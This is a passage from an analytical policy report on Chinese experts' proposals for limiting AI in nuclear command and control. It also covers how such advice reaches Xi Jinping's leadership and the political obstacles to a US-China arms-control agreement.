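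Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. A Chinese working paper on autonomous weapons from July 2022 supports his concern. It accepts that such weapons "could have a high degree of autonomy" as long as they are always under human control (quoted in Su and Yuan 2023, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*). An American negotiator who heard "human control" might expect something much stricter.

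The experts' own work on vocabulary suggests that a shared definition would take time. Brookings and CISS have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and Sisson and Jiang have both taken part. Its members decided to write parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese. According to Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), they published the first terms in August 2024 and added nine in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Dong told China Daily that the aim was partly to understand "why we define things differently". Understanding those differences is useful for scholars, but two governments that want to restrict each other's weapons would need one definition.

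The last of Jiang's main proposals was a dedicated hotline between the two militaries for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. With a hotline, the first government could explain that the response was accidental or unauthorised, or say that it was still investigating.

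Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that hotlines work well with Beijing. Reuters cites her point that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership settles on a response, which "may take days if not longer". That could be too slow for an AI incident, which might leave only minutes to respond.

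Qi has suggested a narrower channel that might partly meet this objection. Its users would establish whether an anomaly was real, faked or spreading, without trying to settle the crisis or assign blame. They would fill in a short template with the time, the affected sector, their confidence about who was responsible and the steps taken to contain it. An officer could send this information more quickly than a political message, but would still need permission, so the template would help only if China's leaders authorised its use in advance.

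Participants in the dialogue had been discussing the paper's ideas for some time. CISS counted 14 rounds of talks by June 2026. In an earlier joint publication, Sisson proposed ranking the risks of military AI, and Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, welcomed this and called for red lines that both countries recognise. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. The White House announced a channel for AI incidents later that month, but American officials had already raised the idea in their own talks with China, so the timing is not good evidence that the paper influenced them.

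### How far they would go

Sun stays closest to the official position. He calls the Lima statement a clear red line and wants other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt it. He would also extend the principle to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect, but doesn't specify which. Neither step would extend the rule further down the chain of command. On military questions, he advises the two governments to build on principles they already share and not to rush into substantive military talks.

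Sun is also the most direct about what he would not support, calling a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic". He says both sides should consider the benefits of combining AI with nuclear systems. He proposes that experts break down nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risks at each step and look for red lines that both sides can accept. That method could eventually produce limits on early warning or decision support, but Sun does not name any.

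Jiang goes much further in his brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. He wants China and the United States to explore a promise not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3, whether by hacking them or by poisoning their data. The promise would cover any kind of attack on those AI systems, whereas his red line in the Brookings paper covers the whole command system but only rules out autonomous attacks. Even together, they would still allow a human to order the bombing of an old radar that uses no AI.

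He is also the only one of these experts to propose a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed platforms, which he would introduce in stages. China and the United States would first agree not to deploy such weapons in disputed areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They would then consult other countries and eventually discuss an international treaty. Starting with disputed areas would make the first step easier, but a submarine or aircraft can leave an area quickly, and its owner is unlikely to disclose where it is.

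For AI inside a country's own command system, Jiang prefers safeguards to prohibitions. He proposes that each government check its nuclear systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use, in what specialists call a fail-safe review. The two governments would also discuss testing, explainable algorithms, kill switches and parallel systems that prevent one failure from disabling everything. In a later essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *What is nuclear order?* (Jiang, 2026), he recommends that governments conduct fail-safe reviews on their own if they cannot agree on anything, and notes that emerging technologies are hard to verify. He admits in the brief that his measures fall far short of credible, verifiable assurances.

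This caution is consistent with what he thinks AI can do. Jiang describes a view among Chinese strategists that AI is a "double-edged sword", which can make NC3 faster and more resilient and improve situational awareness, but can also expose the system to manipulation. Other Chinese writers are more interested in the benefits. The Jamestown Foundation cites scholars who expect AI to process warning data and suggest responses to nuclear threats. An analysis translated by Su and Yuan lists three ways of combining AI with nuclear weapons: better intelligence and decision support, better command systems, and more autonomous launchers with a greater ability to strike on their own. The third would be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the Lima statement.

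Applied to the four kinds of limit that governments might adopt, the public positions look like this.

| Limit | Visible support among the Chinese experts | What supporters would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No AI launch decision | Jiang, Sun and Qi, in line with the official position | AI at the earlier steps |
| No attacks on the other side's NC3 | Jiang | Some attacks that humans order |
| No nuclear warheads on uncrewed platforms | Jiang | At first, deployment outside disputed areas |
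| Limits on decision support and early warning | No named supporter of a ban; Jiang favours safeguards | AI for both purposes |

Two of the four limits thus have only one visible supporter, Jiang. Others may agree with him, but his prominence in English makes Chinese support for stricter limits look broader than the evidence from named experts shows.

The military researchers are hard to place in the table. The National University of Defense Technology analysts explain why cyberattacks on nuclear systems are dangerous, but the Jamestown Foundation does not report that they want an agreement with the United States. The remedies it cites, from analysts writing in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence*, are practical defences: more backup networks, better protection for infrastructure and a layout that is harder for an enemy to map. A military could adopt all of these while also using more AI.

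In the remarks carried by Tencent News, the defence ministry's spokesman also criticised "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", which is the nearest thing to official support for a limit on decision support. Taken literally, this covers software that advises a commander as well as software that replaces him. But "excessively" does not specify how much influence is acceptable, and he was speaking about military AI in general. His remark gives little reason to revise Su and Yuan's 2023 conclusion that Beijing was unlikely to propose rules restricting the development of military AI, because it was integrating the technology so quickly.

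### What published opinions show

Chinese publications are subject to censorship, and scholars who want to keep publishing and travelling learn what they can safely write. A published article therefore shows that the authorities tolerated its argument, but not that the author believes it or that any official agrees.

Chinese experts' support for a ban on AI launch decisions is weak evidence of their private opinions, because scholars take no risk by repeating government policy. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalation and that weapons should remain under human control.

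There is nevertheless good reason to think the support is sincere. Jiang explains that human control is meant to prevent "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, and so to secure the national leadership's absolute control of nuclear weapons. On this view, a machine that acts without authorisation poses much the same problem as a general who does. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, mapped official, military and academic writing and found that the primacy of human control led by the Communist Party is one of its defining principles. A Party loyalist could fully support the ban without caring about arms control, but would have no obvious reason to extend it to software that helps the leadership see an attack coming.

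Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson also find that China uses ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation with national security. Broad calls for "red lines" or "responsible" AI fit that pattern and may serve diplomacy. Jiang's request for a shared definition of human control does not fit, because a precise definition would remove some of that ambiguity. His proposals on NC3 attacks and uncrewed platforms also go beyond anything Beijing has promised. These are better evidence of an independent view than the broad calls are, although a government may let a scholar propose an idea that it can later disown.

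Statements that bring China no diplomatic advantage deserve more weight. Sun could easily have presented China as more restrained than the United States, but he wrote that a complete ban was unrealistic. Qi wrote that neither country was willing to make concessions over its advantage in military AI, and that both wanted to use the technology to change the situation in their favour. This is fairly candid for a Chinese scholar writing about China, and it suggests that the experts do not expect their government to give up useful software.

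Jiang wrote his brief, his Bulletin essay and his part of the Brookings paper in English, for readers whom China would like to reassure. In 2025, he and Ding Yi published an article in Chinese on how the American military's use of AI affects strategic stability. Yuan cites it for the warning that American surveillance could find China's launch sites and upset the nuclear balance. That warning is compatible with Jiang's recommendations, and he makes some of the same complaints in English, but a foreign reader who saw only the recommendations would get a softer impression of the debate.

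Military articles in Chinese are less likely to be written for foreigners, but many of them discuss foreign research or foreign armed forces. Su and Yuan say that one passage by two PLA analysts follows a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. Su and Yuan also present the list of three uses for AI in nuclear weapons as part of Chinese research into its potential, but Yuan gave a very similar list in 2026 when describing what Chinese analysts observe in other nuclear powers. Such a list could be a plan, a forecast or a summary of what the Americans and Russians are doing, and a translated paragraph is often not enough to tell which.

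Chinese experts might reveal more in closed meetings. In May 2024, the month of the official talks in Geneva, American and Chinese experts met unofficially in Thailand, partly because of concerns about nuclear command. Shanahan and a former senior American official asked DefenseScoop (2024), a defence news site, to delay its report until the meeting was over to "protect the process". Confidentiality helps people to speak freely, although the Chinese participants still have to speak in front of one another, and it also keeps their views out of the public record.

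The scholars themselves may not know some of what outsiders want to know. Jiang writes that academics have only a limited understanding of how far any country's military has applied AI, although they need that knowledge to say what meaningful human control would require. He and his civilian colleagues may therefore be recommending safeguards for Chinese systems whose design they have never seen.

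## How expert advice reaches China's leadership

A Chinese scholar who wants to limit AI in nuclear command has to persuade people who know more about the weapons and have more to lose. Outsiders can see very little of this process. Beijing has not explained how it came to approve the Lima statement, so analysts infer how proposals reach the leadership from what they know about Chinese nuclear policy in general. Most of that knowledge concerns warheads and missiles rather than AI.

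Two scholars have done much of the research on how expert advice reaches China's leaders. Tong Zhao, who used to be based in Beijing, is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Nicola Leveringhaus studies Asian security at King's College London. Both argue that China's nuclear experts have lost influence as Xi has centralised power. If they are right, even a strong argument for limiting AI in nuclear weapon systems may never reach anyone who can act on it.

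### The path of a proposal

Suppose a scholar at a Chinese university wrote a report for the government proposing Jiang's idea that China and the United States promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems. The scholar's own university could block the report. According to *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements* (Leveringhaus 2025), Party committees have become more prominent in universities, and newer scholars may face closer scrutiny of what they say and write. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) adds that Xi demands "absolute loyalty" and has warned against "baseless criticism of the central authority", so even raising questions is risky.

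Zhao's chapter on decision-making does not name a nuclear expert who was punished for giving advice, so the risk of punishment is hard to judge. But a scholar might drop an idea just to keep access to officials, and can safely criticise American policy instead. Zhao says Chinese experts now criticise American policy more often and rarely reflect on China's own practices.

The report would probably go next to the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, which also handles AI. Its head could shelve the idea or raise it with other ministries. To support it, he would have to recommend a limit on military systems that he may know little about. He would also have to guess what Xi wants. Zhao explains that Chinese leaders usually give only general instructions on defence, and that the officials who fill in the details would rather exceed Xi's expectations than fall short. Xi has called for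 a stronger nuclear deterrent many times, but his only known public commitment on AI in nuclear decisions is one sentence, so a diplomat who wants to please him has more reason to shelve the idea than to support it.

The PLA would have to give its view, because only the military knows whether and how it plans to attack American command systems. This probably gives it an effective veto, since a general could say that the promise would deprive China of an important wartime option, and no civilian would have the information to contradict him. A general who supported the promise would be giving up a weapon that his own service might want, and he might have to describe it to foreign negotiators.

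The proposal would go next to the Central Military Commission, whose members apart from Xi are military officers. Leveringhaus writes that the Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, make the final decision on any use or threat of strategic weapons, whereas AI Frontiers says that the chairman alone can order a launch. Xi heads both bodies, which makes this difference less important. But both accounts are about using the weapons, and an agreement to restrict them could go through a different process. A Commission member who backed the proposal would risk looking soft on the United States to Xi, who controls his career.

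Xi Jinping could quickly approve a promise to restrict AI in nuclear weapon systems. He has the least to fear from supporting one, because he is the leader to whom others must prove their loyalty. However, he would first have to hear about the proposal, and everyone who could tell him about it has a reason not to.

The real process is surely messier than this sequence. Zhao says that experts with close ties to decision-making bodies still have access to internal information, and one of them might get an idea to the leadership without going through every office. Most of the risks above are deductions from how the system works, since there is no public record of an official who supported a limit on nuclear AI and suffered for it.

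### Scientists and arms control before Xi

China's nuclear scientists once had much better access to the country's leaders. In the early years of the weapons programme, according to Zhao, prominent scientists dealt with them directly and strongly influenced their thinking about nuclear weapons. After China opened up in the late 1970s, many of these scientists also met Western counterparts to discuss arms control. Partly because of these meetings, many senior scientists came to favour restraint and argued for it inside the system.

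According to Leveringhaus, a wider community of engineers, physicists, think-tank analysts and academics contributed to debates on nuclear strategy under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, Xi's two predecessors. Many of them joined exchanges with the United States, including a "Lab-to-Lab" dialogue between nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s. She credits the community with helping to bring about China's signing of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, the best example of Chinese experts contributing to a real limit on nuclear weapons.

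The treaty also shows what experts could and could not achieve. Zhang reports that the current build-up uses warhead designs that China completed before it stopped testing that year. When the leadership gave up testing, the weapons establishment therefore already had designs it could use for decades. An expert who asks the military to give up AI for early warning today is in a weaker position, because the military is still developing that technology.

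Leaders also rejected weapons for their own reasons. The review essay *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) recounts how Deng Xiaoping and like-minded officials ended work on two types of tactical nuclear warhead and decided not to deploy a neutron bomb that China had developed by 1988. Deng wanted to spend the money on economic development and told the military in 1985 to "be patient". Scientists who favoured restraint were therefore giving Deng advice he already wanted to hear.

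Access to the leaders did not protect the scientists either. Zhao writes that between 1969 and 1971, during Mao's Cultural Revolution, political campaigns persecuted about 90 per cent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians at the nuclear research and manufacturing bases. Mao had at least as much personal power as Xi. The experts' influence seems to have depended on what each leader wanted from them and was probably greatest in the decades between Mao and Xi.

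### The evidence that experts have lost influence

The strongest evidence comes from the largest change in Chinese nuclear policy for decades, the construction of some 320 missile silos in China's northern deserts since 2020. Foreign researchers found three large silo fields on commercial satellite images in 2021. Shortly before that, according to Zhao, senior Chinese experts had missed the change and were still arguing that the existing deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvements. Many general security experts in China had missed it too, and they dismissed the foreign reports as Western disinformation. State media said the silos were windmills.

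Zhao describes limited internal debates in which senior civilian experts questioned investing so heavily in missile silos and worried about the effect on strategic stability, particularly if each missile carried several warheads. The military's view prevailed, and the critics eventually went quiet. According to Zhao, experts also had a modest debate around 2016 over whether China should expand its nuclear forces at all, but Xi's personal interest in a stronger arsenal made it irrelevant.

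Secrecy shut out most of the experts in these examples, but leaders consulted a few and overruled them. Better channels for advice might bring in the excluded experts, but they would not make leaders any more likely to follow the advice.

Zhao thinks secrecy has become much worse. He says stricter rules have cut many nuclear experts off from internal discussions, and the political climate discourages them from privately sharing even published information with one another. As a result, many know less than foreign specialists about some aspects of their own country's arsenal. Unofficial (Track II) talks with Americans increasingly need government approval, so a Chinese participant probably has official permission to attend but may have no inside information and little influence at home.

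Leveringhaus agrees that the experts' influence has "seemingly" declined. She also attributes this to the pandemic's limits on travel and to some senior specialists reaching retirement age. The next generation could be more closely aligned with the Party and know less about strategy. But she says the effects are still unknown, and warns against assuming that younger experts will support a larger arsenal or that Beijing has lost interest in arms control.

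Agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide, because Leveringhaus cites Zhao for several of the main points, including the experts' surprise at the silos and the retirement of senior specialists. Zhao relies partly on private conversations with Chinese experts, which other researchers cannot check. Experts who have lost influence may also be more willing to talk to a former colleague in Washington than those who still advise the leadership, who have good reason to say nothing.

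Zhang attributes the same events to a change of adversary. In his account, China's leaders stopped building up their nuclear force once they could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011, when they came to see the United States as the main adversary, they decided the old force was too small, and they set the scale of the new one during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. On this reading, even a scientist with direct access to Xi might have lost the argument about silos, because the threat had changed.

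Zhang and Zhao disagree about why the arsenal grew, but both attribute the decision to the leader's judgement. Neither shows that expert advice could have stopped the build-up. Experts' loss of influence may matter more for AI, where Xi is less likely to have fixed views and the details are more technical, but the evidence does not settle this. In a 2025 commentary for RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani say only that centralisation has made it uncertain how far China's nuclear scientists and engineers can influence decisions.

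### What the diplomats do not know

Foreign governments mostly discuss nuclear weapons with Chinese diplomats, who may know little about how the military plans to use them. Zhao gives the example of Fu Cong, who headed the Department of Arms Control in 2019 and later became China's ambassador to the United Nations. Fu confidently told an international conference that early-warning counterstrike would be incompatible with no first use, though the PLA evidently sees no contradiction. According to Zhao, Fu apparently did not know that China was already pursuing the capability.

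Fu may have known more than he admitted, since a diplomat's job is to defend official positions. But Zhao has also found in his own conversations that senior Chinese diplomats are often unaware of authoritative PLA documents on nuclear threats. These documents consider threatening nuclear use to deter conventional attacks on strategic targets, which he thinks would violate the spirit of no first use. Chinese diplomats have recently described the country's policy as minimum deterrence, but Zhao told Kuo (2025), in the Sinica podcast episode *Transcript*, that it was hard to know whether they spoke for the whole system.

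The military has little to gain by sharing what it knows with diplomats. Diplomats regularly talk to foreigners, so every briefing increases the risk of a leak. A diplomat who knew the details could also ask awkward questions or propose limits on specific systems. Zhao argues that Xi's support for a stronger arsenal already shields the PLA's operational decisions from outside oversight. By briefing diplomats, the PLA would voluntarily give up some of that freedom.

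Because of this split, Chinese diplomats could give sincere but false assurances about AI. A negotiator might tell the Americans that no software in China's warning system can issue an alert on its own, without knowing that a military institute had installed such software the year before. If American intelligence found out, Washington would probably conclude that he had lied. Even exchanging definitions honestly would be difficult, because the negotiator would have to ask the PLA what "human control" means in practice and might receive only the official phrase.

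The problem is less serious for a broad principle. Diplomats can negotiate a statement about who decides to use nuclear weapons without knowing anything about radar software, but they would need the military's cooperation from the start to negotiate a limit on AI in early warning or decision support.

### What the purges may have done to the Rocket Force

The officers with the relevant knowledge have had particular reason to be careful since 2023, when Xi's anti-corruption campaign removed the commander of the Rocket Force, Li Yuchao, his deputies Liu Guangbin and Zhang Zhenzhong, and a former commander, Zhou Yaning. Leveringhaus explains that the authorities define corruption broadly, to include substandard equipment and faulty missiles as well as leaks and disloyalty to the Party. International Intrigue's newsletter report *A shake-up in China's nuclear command* mentions a related investigation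 into military personnel accused of "forming cliques and colluding in private".

Zhao writes in Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026) that these purges have made generals increasingly afraid of being seen as disloyal, and therefore less willing to support politically risky initiatives such as arms-control negotiations. The same fear could silence an officer who thinks AI makes false warnings more likely. He would normally test the idea on a few trusted colleagues, then explain the weakness to civilians and perhaps to foreign experts. Each step could now look like forming a clique, leaking secrets or doubting Xi's plans for a stronger force, while saying nothing is fairly safe.

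But Zhao's claim about the generals is an inference. The article does not identify any officer who withdrew support for negotiations, or show that many officers supported them before the purges. Neither scholar links the removal of the four Rocket Force leaders to their views on arms control. Many militaries oppose limits on their weapons, and the PLA might have done so even without the purges.

The purges make officers less likely to propose limits on AI themselves, but perhaps also less likely to resist limits that come from Xi. If he clearly wanted an agreement, frightened generals would have strong reasons to support it quickly and praise it.

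Corruption in the military might give Xi a reason to want some safeguards. *Assessing China's Nuclear Decision-Making* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, notes that he depends on often corrupt military organisations to carry out his nuclear plans. Zhao mentions reports of missiles filled with water and silo lids that would not open. A leader who had received such reports might reasonably want the army's warning software tested before he relied on it. However, Xi could order those tests in secret without promising the Americans anything.

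### How Xi could still say yes

The Lima statement is the best evidence against a purely pessimistic account. China accepted a limit on nuclear AI even though nobody under Xi dared to support one. Centralisation may have helped, because once Xi had decided to endorse the statement, no general or ministry could openly oppose him. A leader who had to bargain with a powerful defence establishment might have taken much longer.

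This could also explain why China refused in Geneva and agreed in Lima six months later. The officials in Geneva could have got into trouble for making a promise about nuclear weapons that Xi had not approved, but not for refusing. In Lima, Xi could make the promise himself. If so, the experts need not have persuaded anyone between the two meetings. This is only a deduction, because the instructions that China's officials took to Geneva are secret.

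Since the two readouts matched, officials had probably negotiated the sentence beforehand, and someone on the Chinese side had probably cleared it with the leadership. A short proposal about nuclear AI can evidently reach China's top leaders when a summit gives officials a reason to send it.

The Lima sentence was also safe for experts to recommend. Because it protected Xi's own hold on the launch decision, supporting it showed loyalty. Experts can't make a similar argument for limits on early warning, which could leave Xi with less information in a crisis, or for a ban on attacking American command systems, which would take away one of his options. Lima therefore shows that centralisation does not prevent agreement, but it is weak evidence of whether an expert could get a proposal with drawbacks for Xi through the same system.

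What happened afterwards supports this narrower reading. According to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation from November 2026, no official talks on AI in nuclear decisions followed the statement. If Chinese officials try to exceed Xi's expectations, they might have been expected to offer definitions or further limits once he had endorsed the principle. They apparently did not take one sentence as an instruction to do more. Compare his order in March 2021 to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence, which Zhao treats as a sign of real urgency. (The change of administration in Washington did not help either.)

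In Foreign Affairs, Zhao recommends that Trump use this concentration of power by raising the prevention of nuclear war directly with Xi, which he considers the best way to engage the bureaucracy beneath him. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Clubic. If Xi gives it real support, a Chinese diplomat would have an authorised reason to ask the military about its warning systems, and an expert could present a proposal as help with Xi's own initiative. Both would face less risk, although the PLA could still refuse to answer.

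### What is known about the leadership's own view

According to China's readouts, Xi has endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and over AI in general. Only Bessent reports that Xi extended this principle to major military operations. None of this shows what Xi thinks about software that detects an attack, assesses whether it is real or recommends a response.

RSIS found that China's AI policies did not address nuclear command, and that the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention military uses. In July 2026 Xi chaired a meeting on the military uses of AI, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). The meeting shows that he takes the subject seriously, but not whether he favours limits.

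The remaining evidence comes from people who may or may not know what China's leaders think. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told the New York Times that the danger of AI amplifying false data is a major consideration for Beijing. He is well placed for a scholar, but he is not an official, and the newspaper's investigation contained no official statement from Beijing. Even accounts of Xi's general views on nuclear weapons are partly second-hand. Zhao takes some of those views from a 2014 article by Sun Mingfu, a professor at the missile force's college, about remarks Xi made at a closed meeting in 2012. It is a reasonable guess that Xi would reject limits on early warning because he wants a stronger deterrent, but he is not known to have said so and may never have been asked.

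## The political cost to Beijing of an arms-control agreement with Washington

Xi could see a limit on AI as a bad deal even if experts supported it and it required the military to give up almost nothing, because it would be an agreement with the United States about nuclear weapons. Chinese officials have explained at length why they distrust such agreements, so this obstacle is better documented than the ones inside the Chinese system. But they were nearly always discussing warheads, missiles or arms-control talks in general, so applying their objections to a limit on AI is partly guesswork.

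### Politics before nuclear weapons

After Biden and Xi's video summit in November 2021, Jake Sullivan said they had agreed to "look to begin to carry forward discussion on strategic stability". Nearly three years later, according to Zhao, the two governments had made little progress. They may have understood "strategic stability" differently. An American arms-control official would expect such a discussion to cover missiles and warheads. Chinese leaders use the term to mean the stability of the whole relationship, and would first want the United States to accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist with it peacefully and respect what they call China's core interests.

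China's list of core interests once covered only sovereignty over Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, but an official definition from 2011 added the political system, social stability and the conditions for economic development. Under the longer list, an American speech about human rights or a ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies could be a violation. Zhao writes that Chinese officials have suggested both are violations, without explaining exactly what they want Washington to do. American officials therefore fear that a promise to respect core interests would only lead to more demands. China also has not explained how an American president could make such a promise when he cannot bind Congress or his successor.

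Zhao argues that China puts politics first because its leaders consider political threats, above all threats to Communist Party rule, more dangerous than nuclear escalation. They also think the risk of a military clash makes Washington more careful in political disputes, including those over Taiwan. By this logic, an agreement that reduced the danger of nuclear war without addressing the political disputes could remove a restraint on Washington.

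In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese technical expert describes two schools of thought among Chinese experts. One treats nuclear weapons as one factor among many and has wide influence among academics and people who conduct foreign policy. The author's own school uses "strategic stability" much as Americans do. Its members often attend nuclear dialogues, so American participants tend to meet Chinese experts who already share their understanding of the term. The author suspects a similar problem on the American side, where participants may favour strategic stability but cannot stop their government from building weapons that undermine it.

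### The suspension of July 2024

China followed this sequence most openly in July 2024, when it made arms-control talks conditional on American policy towards Taiwan, a practice diplomats call linkage.

The United States and China held consultations on arms control and non-proliferation in Washington in November 2023, and the Americans wanted another round. On 17 July 2024, a reporter from the state-run China News Service asked about American complaints that Beijing had not replied substantively to their suggestions. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), Lin answered that continued US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that China had decided to "hold off discussion" on a new round. He said China was willing to stay in communication,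 but that Washington had to respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions". He did not specify which sales would have to stop.

*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that the US State Department replied the same day that the decision "undermines strategic stability". As Beijing uses the term, the arms sales to Taiwan had already undermined strategic stability.

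The sequence of events helps to show how much the sales explain.

| Date | American support for Taiwan's military | Talks with China |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Offer of $80 million in military financing | |
| November 2023 | | Arms-control consultations in Washington |
| December 2023 | Approval of $300 million in electronics and support | |
| January 2024 | | White House urges Beijing to answer its ideas on reducing risk |
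| February 2024 | Approval of a further $75 million | |
| April 2024 | Biden signs a law with $2 billion in military financing | |
| May 2024 | | AI talks in Geneva |
| June 2024 | Approval of $300 million in aircraft parts and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions | |
| July 2024 | | China suspends the arms-control consultations |
| November 2024 | | Lima statement |

The complaint had a factual basis. Washington approved sales worth about $1 billion in seven months, including two packages in the six weeks before Lin spoke, although Liang notes that an approval does not always lead to a contract or a delivery. But according to an AFP report on SpaceWar, the White House was already waiting for a reply in January. Washington had announced only the first of those sales by then. China had also held the November consultations three months after the $80 million offer, the Biden administration's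 first use of that programme, normally reserved for sovereign states, to finance an arms transfer to Taiwan. Beijing evidently could hold arms-control talks while Washington armed Taiwan, and it had stopped responding before most of the sales it later blamed.

Disputes over Taiwan have not kept Beijing from engaging with Washington on AI. Chinese officials met the Americans in Geneva to discuss AI weeks after Biden signed the $2 billion into law, and Xi accepted the Lima statement four months after the suspension. One explanation is that Beijing does not count AI as arms control and so exempts it from the linkage. Another is that officials raise Taiwan when they already have other reasons to avoid a conversation. If the first is right, an American negotiator could avoid the linkage by keeping an AI proposal out of the arms-control channel. If the second is right, China might discuss AI readily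 until the proposal affected something it wanted to keep, and then bring up Taiwan.

If Beijing sees nuclear talks as leverage, an agreement on AI would give up some of it, because the talks provide leverage only while Washington wants them and does not have them. The Lima sentence gave up very little, since China could still withhold the talks on warheads and missiles that American officials wanted most. A detailed agreement with regular meetings between military experts would give up more.

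There is little evidence that withholding talks has worked. In 2024 Zhao judged the strategy counterproductive, because it had brought Washington no closer to a political settlement and had strengthened American interest in military countermeasures. He writes in Foreign Affairs that Washington has been more cautious about Taiwan since Trump returned to office, but that Beijing credits its own stronger nuclear force for this.

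In theory, Beijing could cite chip export controls, as it has Taiwan, as a reason to suspend nuclear talks. Lin condemned American attempts to "block and suppress" China's chip industry at the July 2024 briefing, but he was answering a separate question and did not connect the issue to the suspended consultations. Xi also endorsed human control over AI while in Shenzhen, days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The link between chips and nuclear talks therefore remains an inference from China's broad definition of its core interests.

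### The official case

China published its own terms for arms control in November 2025, when its State Council Information Office issued *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the country's first white paper on the subject in 20 years. *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, calls it the first statement of Chinese nuclear policy since the build-up became public, although China had submitted working papers on nuclear policy to a conference in July 2024.

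The government first argues that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility for disarmament. It says they should make deep cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding, and that the other nuclear states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The white paper does not define those conditions or set a number. The argument still has some force, because the United States could halve its stockpile and have about three times as many warheads as China. In February 2026 Washington chose not to renew New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, because it did not want restrictions that excluded China. That probably made it easier for China to argue that others should make cuts first.

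The second argument concerns China's proposal that the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. China sent the other four a draft treaty in January 1994 and repeated the proposal in July 2024, when it said a political statement would also be acceptable. In between, it obtained smaller promises. Russia agreed to mutual no first use in 1994, China and the United States declared in 1998 that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other, and all five states made a similar declaration in 2000.

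A Chinese diplomat could fairly argue that a no-first-use pledge deals with the larger danger. The United States asks China to promise that a human will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but keeps the option for its own president to use them first. The State Council Information Office describes that kind of position as hypocritical, accusing unnamed governments of "creating crises while calling for the reduction of nuclear risks". It also argues that no risk-reduction measure can apply to every nuclear state, because their forces, policies and security environments differ so much.

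Washington has its own reasons for refusing a no-first-use pledge. According to Zhao, it considers the option of nuclear escalation stabilising in a war over Taiwan. Allies, especially Japan, worry that China would use conventional force more freely if it did not fear American nuclear weapons. Such a pledge is also hard to trust in a crisis, and Zhao argues in Foreign Affairs that a negotiated one would not be credible enough to settle either side's fears.

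China's official case is much stronger against a cap on warheads than against a limit on AI. Two countries with very different arsenals can both promise to keep launch decisions under human control without giving the one with more warheads an advantage. China accepted the Lima statement although Washington had neither cut its arsenal nor adopted a no-first-use policy, so neither step was a precondition for that principle. The Chinese government's claim to have exercised the "utmost restraint" is also hard to reconcile with its recent nuclear build-up.

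### Accepting an American agenda

To negotiate about its nuclear forces, Beijing would have to acknowledge that it is expanding them. Zhao recounts that the diplomat Fu Cong called Western claims of an expansion untrue. Officials described the changes as modernisation for reliability and safety. A rule about AI would largely avoid this embarrassment because it does not depend on the size of the arsenal.

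Beijing would find it harder to avoid appearing to follow an American lead. Chinese officials blame tensions with the United States entirely on outside causes, and Zhao says the system does not let them admit, even internally, that China's conduct has contributed. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington with a reputation as a moderate, has attributed American hostility to deep-rooted racism. After years of such statements, Xi would need to explain why China should join the Americans in making nuclear promises. But he controls the press and could present the agreement as an American concession, so it would probably do him less political damage at home than it would do a US president, who would face critics in Congress.

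He may worry more about how an agreement would look in Washington. Zhao cites Wang Jisi, a foreign-policy scholar at Peking University, as saying that the most common Chinese view is that American strategy will not change until China is the more powerful country. Someone who believes this would expect one concession to invite pressure for another.

Beijing also has a historical reason to be wary of American concepts. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of the arms-reduction talks of the 1980s and early 1990s, finds that Washington used the idea of strategic stability to tip the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union. The two countries understood the term differently, and the 1991 treaty reflected the American understanding. A government that knew this history would have good reason to argue over definitions before discussing weapons, though the study does not show that Chinese negotiators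 have it in mind. Beijing's refusal to adopt the American name for the "Super Intelligence" dialogue may be a small example of the same caution.

### Transparency about a smaller arsenal

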